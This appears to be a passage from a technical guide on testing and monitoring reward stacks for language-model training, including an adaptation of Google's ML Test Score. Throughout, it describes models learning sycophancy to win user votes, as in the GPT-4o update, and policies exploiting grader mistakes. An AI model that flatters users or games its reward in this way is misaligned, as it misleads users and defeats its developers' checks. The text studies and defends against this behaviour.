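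An A/B test assigns the old and new models at random, so differences in the results can be attributed to the change of model. Assignment should be by user rather than by response, because a chatbot's memory and a user's habits build up over many conversations.

To prepare for a rollback, the team should keep the old model and its system prompt ready to deploy together, and practise the switch in advance. Rolling back a model doesn't remove the data collected while it was in use. Users' votes on a flattering model's responses could still train the next reward model, so the team has to mark the votes with the model version and decide whether to exclude them.

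#### When approval is both the reward and the release metric

When a model was trained to win user votes, as with the GPT-4o update, an A/B test based on those votes is weak evidence that the model is good for users. A rise in approval shows that the reward model predicted votes correctly, but it doesn't test the assumption behind the developer's choice of reward, that approval reflects what is good for users.

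Continuing the example, suppose approval on advice prompts is 70% for the old model and 73% for the new one. Praise appears in 47% of the new model's answers. Approval is 78% for those answers and about 68.6% for the rest, which is slightly below the old model's average. The whole gain may therefore come from the praise. The prompts that attract praise could also be easier to answer well, so the team should compare the two models on the same kinds of prompt before concluding this.

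Other common release metrics have a similar weakness. OpenAI also compared side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in its A/B tests, but people who like agreeable answers may prefer them and use the model more often. More independent measures include fact-checks of a sample of answers, ratings by experts who did not ask the question, and surveys that ask users a few days later whether the advice was useful.

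After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would test models before launch. Volunteers can describe problems that no metric measures, though they may not be typical users. OpenAI had considered the update too subtle to announce, and afterward concluded that it should not treat any launch as small.

### Finding problems that nobody predicted

Some monitoring methods only detect problems a team already knows to look for. A sycophancy test will miss other problems, and a list of creature words can catch overuse of "goblin" but not the next verbal tic. To find problems it hasn't anticipated, a team can rank all words by how much more frequent they have become, group similar responses and look for groups that are growing, or compare scores from graders that count toward the reward with scores from graders given zero weight. It can also read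 random rollouts and collect complaints in users' own words.

Wang and colleagues' agents show that such a search can work. The agents weren't told which shortcuts to look for, but one detected that phrases about empowerment were becoming more common in high-scoring responses and identified when the change happened to within one step. But each run contained only one deliberate bias, and the researchers left combinations of biases for future work.

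Searches without a hypothesis mostly find changes. They are likely to miss a habit the starting policy already had, or one that appears only in conditions the team never samples. They also find many harmless changes, and someone has to decide which matter. OpenAI measured the first rise in "goblin" months before it considered the habit a problem.

If such a search suggests that two rewards interact, confirming it still takes an ablation.

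## Scoring a reward stack with the ML Test Score

A team that has run only some of these checks may want to know how ready its reward stack is overall. The ML Test Score, Google's 2017 rubric, gives production teams a single number for readiness.

### How the rubric works

Breck and colleagues divide 28 tests into four groups of seven, covering data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting and sharing the results, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. All tests are worth the same because their importance varies from team to team. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team can't make up for poor monitoring with excellent infrastructure.

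| Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0 | More a research project than a production system |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Some testing, but possibly serious holes in reliability |
| Above 1, up to 2 | A first pass at the basics; may need more investment |
| Above 2, up to 3 | Reasonably tested, but more could be automatic |
| Above 3, up to 5 | Strong automated testing and monitoring, suitable for mission-critical systems |
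| Above 5 | Exceptional |

The tests come from experience with Google's production systems, and the researchers checked them in structured interviews with 36 of the company's teams. No more than 80% of the teams had adopted any one test, though at least half had made some progress on most tests. The researchers call the check for training-serving skew perhaps the most important test and the least implemented.

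The interviews also found that several teams assumed a larger upstream service would notice problems in their data, while several others left monitoring to a larger downstream system. A bad reward model can go unnoticed in a laboratory in the same way if the preference team expects the final evaluations to expose it and the evaluation team expects the preference team to have tested it. An interaction between two rewards is even easier to overlook, because each grader's owner can truthfully report that their own grader works.

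### Which tests carry over

The table sorts the 28 tests by how well they fit a reward stack. Some placements are debatable.

| Group | Carries over unchanged | Needs a new definition | Reference value disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Cost of each feature; rules on permitted inputs; privacy; tested input code | Schema; speed of adding features | Every feature is beneficial |
| Model | Inclusion | Reviewed specifications; offline and online metrics correlate; effect of staleness; simpler baseline; data slices | Tuned hyperparameters |
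| Infrastructure | Unit-tested specifications; integration test; debugging; canary release | Reproducible training; validation before release; rollback | None |
| Monitoring | Dependency changes; numerical stability; computing performance | Data invariants; training-serving skew; model age | Quality on live data |

Of the 28 tests in the ML Test Score, 12 carry over to a reward stack, 13 need a new definition, and three lose the reference value they compare against. That value is normally a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. For example, an advertising team can check its predictions against whether users clicked. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a user's vote, which may already be one of the rewards.

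### Reproducibility, review and tuning

Training is reproducible if the same data produces identical models. Breck and colleagues explain that random numbers, initialisation order and parallel threads often prevent this. In reinforcement learning, the data also differs between runs, because a rounding difference can change one token in one rollout, which can change the rest of the response, its score, the update and every later rollout.

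A team can still test two weaker forms of reproducibility. Given the same stored rollouts and scores, the training code should compute the same advantages, since this step involves no sampling. A repeated run should produce behaviour rates within the usual variation between seeds. Suppose the models from five runs endorse a user's false claim in 5% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point across runs. If the variation is roughly normal, the rate for a sixth run should fall within about three points of that average 95% of the time. A rate of 9% would suggest that something in the stack has changed.

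The rubric also requires a team to review every model specification and keep it in a version-controlled repository. For a reward stack, the specification includes judge prompts, weights, gates and data filters as well as code. A reviewer can't tell from the size of a weight change how it will affect training. In the train example, raising the format weight from 0.2 to 1 changes B's advantage from +0.58 to −0.14, so training would discourage a correct answer because it lacks a box. Reviewers could see such effects if each proposed change included the recomputed advantages for a few hundred stored groups.

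Hyperparameters are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate. Teams tune them by comparing results, and in supervised learning they usually compare the error on a validation set. A team can't choose reward weights by maximising the total reward, because the weights define that total. For example, doubling every weight doubles the total but leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

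The team therefore has to judge the weights by a measure from outside the stack. It also needs a second outside measure for the final comparison, because choosing among many settings favours those that happened to do well on the first. Tuning can also reveal hidden reliability problems, as Breck and colleagues note. If a behaviour changes sharply when one weight moves from 0.5 to 0.6, the team should find out why before settling on either value.

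### Staleness, simpler stacks and slices

A production team can measure the effect of staleness by running small A/B tests with models of different ages. For a reward model, the relevant age is usually how far the policy has moved since the team collected the preference data. The team can measure how accuracy changes with this distance by having people label rollouts from several checkpoints. Suppose the reward model agrees with the labelers on 78% of pairs at the start, 75% at a KL divergence of 5 and 66% at a divergence of 10. A team that requires 70% agreement should collect new preferences before the divergence reaches 8.

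Calendar age still matters for some graders, because an answer key that names current office-holders goes out of date even if the policy never changes. Breck and colleagues also warn that if one engineer retrains a model by hand once or twice a year, the process may be hard to repeat after that engineer leaves. A reward model reused across several runs could have the same problem.

The test for a simpler baseline compares a model with a basic alternative, such as a linear model with few features. A team with eight reward signals could train a policy on only the two or three most important ones and compare the results on outside measures. If the difference is within the variation between seeds, the smaller stack is the better choice because three signals have only three pairs that could interact, compared with 28 for eight signals.

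Data slices are subsets that a team evaluates separately. Breck and colleagues give the example of a model whose overall accuracy improves by 1% while its accuracy for one country drops by 50%. According to OpenAI, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, so a habit that became 40 percentage points more common there would raise the overall rate by only one point. In a reward stack, the prompts to which each reward applies are natural slices, and the remaining prompts can show whether behavior learned from that reward has transferred to them.

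A limit on slice error is useful only if the slice has enough data. One suggested release rule requires the error on a slice to rise by less than 1% from the previous model. If the true error is 5% for both models and the team tests each on a separate random sample of 1,000 prompts, chance alone will produce a rise of at least one percentage point about 15% of the time. Using the same prompts for both models usually reduces this noise.

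### Integration tests and rollback

An integration test runs the whole pipeline automatically to confirm that its parts work together. The teams interviewed at Google had adopted it much less than most other tests, and those that had one often left out training, partly because their training code was a collection of scripts and manual steps.

A test of a reward stack could train a small model for 20 steps with every grader running. It would confirm that each grader scored the rollouts it should, that the logged total matches the weighted sum of the signals, and that the sampler receives the updated policy. It should also interrupt the run and resume from a checkpoint. To check that rewards affect training, the team can temporarily reward a harmless word and see whether it becomes more common in the model's outputs.

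Twenty steps are too few to reveal most learned interactions, so larger trials are still necessary. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess model behaviour and validate its safeguards.

The rubric's rollback test covers only the model that users receive. If a reward turns out to be faulty, a team may also have to restore an earlier training checkpoint, the previous graders and clean fine-tuning data.

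A team can also withdraw access while it repairs a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

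### Scoring an invented stack

Suppose a team has redefined the tests for its reward stack and gets these results:

| Group | Automated tests | Manual tests | Tests not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Model | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Infrastructure | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The final score is 2, the top of the band for a first pass at the basics. The four totals average about 4.4, which would have put the stack in the band for mission-critical systems. The minimum better describes this team, which has built its stack carefully but would miss many of the faults that develop during training.

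Suppose a team's three monitoring tests cover numerical stability, dependency changes and computing performance. These are the only monitoring tests that apply to a reward stack without changes. The team doesn't monitor data invariants, skew, grader age or live quality, and to do so it would have to work out what each of those tests means for a reward stack.

Using the minimum can also hide useful work. If the team automated its two manual infrastructure tests, the infrastructure total would rise to 7 but the score would stay at 2. Breck and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and say its effect on adoption is not yet known.

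### Applying the rubric to the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update provides some evidence on six of the tests:

| Test | What OpenAI reported | Apparently met? |
|---|---|---|
| Validation before release | Offline evaluations and safety evaluations | Yes |
| Canary release | A/B test with a small number of users | Yes |
| Rollback | Full return to the earlier model in about 24 hours | Yes, though not quickly |
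| Quality on live data | Monitoring of early usage and feedback | At least partly |
| Every feature is beneficial | Each change had looked beneficial individually | Yes, if a change counts as a feature |
| Offline and online metrics correlate | Both looked good before launch | Unclear |

No test in the rubric checks whether two training signals interact. The closest test requires every feature to be beneficial, but a team can pass it by testing each feature alone. Removing one change at a time from OpenAI's update could have exposed a harmful combination, but only if OpenAI had measured sycophancy, and the rubric leaves the choice of measure to the team.

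The ML Test Score would also have given little weight to the one warning OpenAI had, which was its testers' impressions of the model. Under the scoring rule, such impressions earn half a point only if the team documents and shares them. Breck and colleagues describe a team that relied heavily on informal impressions from using its own product, and they object that this does not protect users who are very different from the team. The criticism is fair, but at OpenAI the testers' impressions were more informative than the metrics.

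The public account provides too little evidence to calculate a score. It covers only one of the seven monitoring tests. If OpenAI earned half a point for that test, its monitoring total could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.5, depending on the other six. The missing evidence does not count against the company, since an explanation of one failure need not cover code review or numerical stability.

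### Where the rubric stops

Breck and colleagues focus largely on supervised systems that train continuously and serve predictions quickly, although they expect most of their recommendations to apply more widely. One of their interviews revealed a gap that matters for reward stacks. The team's data was too diverse for human raters to produce training labels, so the team built a simple heuristic to generate labels and trained a model on them. Raters consistently judged the heuristic good and the trained model much better.

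The ML Test Score concludes that the heuristic itself needed a level of testing that the rubric did not cover. A grader has a similar role because it also supplies the signal another model learns from. But the policy can change its responses to exploit a grader's mistakes, so a reward stack needs this testing more than that team's heuristic did.

### Proposed additions

The following four tests are proposals, not part of the published rubric:

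1. **Pairwise ablation for every new signal.** Before adding a reward, the team measures its interaction with each existing one.
2. **An independent behaviour measure.** The team tracks at least one important behaviour that no reward, gate, data filter or checkpoint selection rule uses.
3. **Fresh labels for current rollouts.** People regularly check each learned grader on responses from the latest policy.
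4. **Stated influence.** The team writes down how much each signal should contribute to the variance of the total reward, and investigates when the measured share leaves that range.

The pairwise ablation takes the most compute. Suppose a team adds a ninth signal to a stack of eight. It needs to train with both the old and new stacks, and with each of the original eight signals removed in turn from each stack. That makes 2 + 16 = 18 runs with one seed each. If the team already has comparable runs for the original stack and its eight single removals, it needs only nine new ones. A practical compromise is to test all eight pairs on a small model and repeat only the suspicious ones at full size.

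This test can find harmful interactions only in behaviours the team measures, so the independent measure matters just as much, and ideally the team would have several. For the GPT-4o update, a pairwise ablation that measured only helpfulness and user approval might have made the update look even better.

It would be sensible to report these tests separately, as launch requirements, so that the original score stays comparable with older scores. Adding them to the existing groups would let a team skip all four and still score well.

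### Later rubrics

Later rubrics mostly assess finished applications. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), which describes release management for language model applications, criticises the ML Test Score for focusing on traditional machine learning rather than the difficulties of generative AI. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021) recommends a scorecard like the ML Test Score for reviewing data pipelines and test suites when a team integrates a model into a production system.

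Some of these frameworks also prevent strengths in one area from making up for a weakness in another. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) gives a prompt a weighted score from 0 to 100, but each readiness level also has a minimum for each of five dimensions, including reliability and safety. A sample report in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) gives a system 84 out of 100 for quality but only level 1 of 5 for maturity, because nobody has unit-tested its source code. The system needs level 5 because it is critical to the business.

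*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) produces a readiness score for language model applications, including those that retrieve documents. This score can be noisy. On one dataset, the ten best runs score between 0.810 and 0.860. Two of them use GPT-4.1 mini with the same listed settings except for the random seed, yet they score 0.860 and 0.818. A single run would therefore be a poor basis for choosing between two of these systems.

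Reinforcement learning has had less attention. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) presents a production service for contextual reinforcement learning whose aims include safeguards and full reproducibility. But *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) still found few papers on systems issues in the field, and suggests this may be partly because companies deploy other machine learning much more widely.

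The checklist in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is closer to what a reward stack needs. Its 12 items include tuned baselines, at least five random seeds, documented data sources, reported failures and an ablation for the main claim. But it is meant for judging research projects, and it averages the items, so a project could score 92% with no ablation, or 100% with a single ablation and no measurement of interactions.

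### Do higher scores mean fewer failures?

Breck and colleagues compared their score bands with a number of Google systems and found that the band descriptions generally matched other qualitative impressions of those systems. This suggests that the score reflects what engineers mean by readiness, but the paper does not report whether systems with higher scores failed less often.

*Adoption and Effects of Software Engineering Best Practices in Machine Learning* (2020) surveyed 313 practitioners about 29 practices. Adopting certain sets of practices predicted perceived effects such as software quality and traceability. Because the survey measured both adoption and perceived effects, people who believed in a practice may have been more likely to report that it worked.

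Evidence from ordinary software, where scores can be compared with recorded problems, is discouraging. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) studied about 2,400 software packages with automatic security scores from 0 to 10. Each additional point was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, although the score explained only 4% of the variation.

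Popularity, which the researchers could not control for, may explain this result, rather than good practices making software less secure. Widely used packages may have both better practices and more people looking for faults. Similarly, a laboratory that monitors its models closely could look less safe than a careless one because it would find and report more incidents.

A score may predict outcomes better if its designers fit it to recorded outcomes. In *ProdPilot*, Khalid, Asif and colleagues (2026) used 684 real deployments of web projects to train a model that predicts from a code audit whether a project will deploy successfully. Its AUROC was 0.909 on projects not used for training. The approach is sound, although it is much easier to establish whether a web project deploys than whether a language model has learned an undesirable behavior.

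A single laboratory would struggle to collect enough data to tell whether releases with higher scores have fewer incidents. Suppose it makes 20 major releases and has incidents after four of the ten with lower scores and one of the ten with higher scores. If the score had no relation to incidents, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about 30% of the time. Several laboratories would have to pool their scores and incident records to learn much.

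### Working to the score

Once a score affects launches or reputations, teams have a reason to raise it in the easiest way. Google had already seen some of this with ordinary software tests. The ML Test Score was inspired by Test Certified, a Google programme described in Abseil's *Testing Overview*. The programme had five levels, and an internal dashboard showed every team's level. Teams soon began to compete. This social pressure had benefits, since Test Certified helped more than 1,500 projects improve their testing before an automated system replaced it in 2015.

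The same account describes how a target can limit effort. Teams often require tests to run at least 80% of the lines of code, but engineers come to treat this minimum as a maximum. Running a line also doesn't show that it worked correctly.

The ML Test Score has similar weaknesses. Every test is worth the same, so the team with the invented stack could raise its monitoring total and final score from 2 to 3 by automating its manual checks of dependency changes and computing performance. Its description would change to "reasonably tested", even though it would still have no monitoring for skew or live quality. A team could also earn credit for an alarm with a threshold so high that it never goes off, or for an ablation that tests a behaviour the removed reward was unlikely to affect.

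Poorly designed tests can raise a score even when no one intends to cheat. Zahan and colleagues found that some checks in the security scorecard looked for dangerous settings in a project's automated workflows, and gave full marks to projects that had no automated workflows. A reward stack could earn a point in the same way if its test for grader disagreement passed whenever only one grader returned a score.

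One defence is to have someone other than a test's owner confirm that it works. Khalid and colleagues' system verifies repairs independently, accepting a repair only if the check that originally failed now passes. In a trial on 23 sample projects, it rejected 25 of the 237 repairs reported as applied.

For a reward stack, the reviewer could plant faults in a copy of the system without telling the test's owner which ones. For example, the reviewer might change the judge's version, leave a reference answer empty, or make one grader return the same score for every rollout. A test would keep its point in the score only if it caught the fault it was meant to catch.
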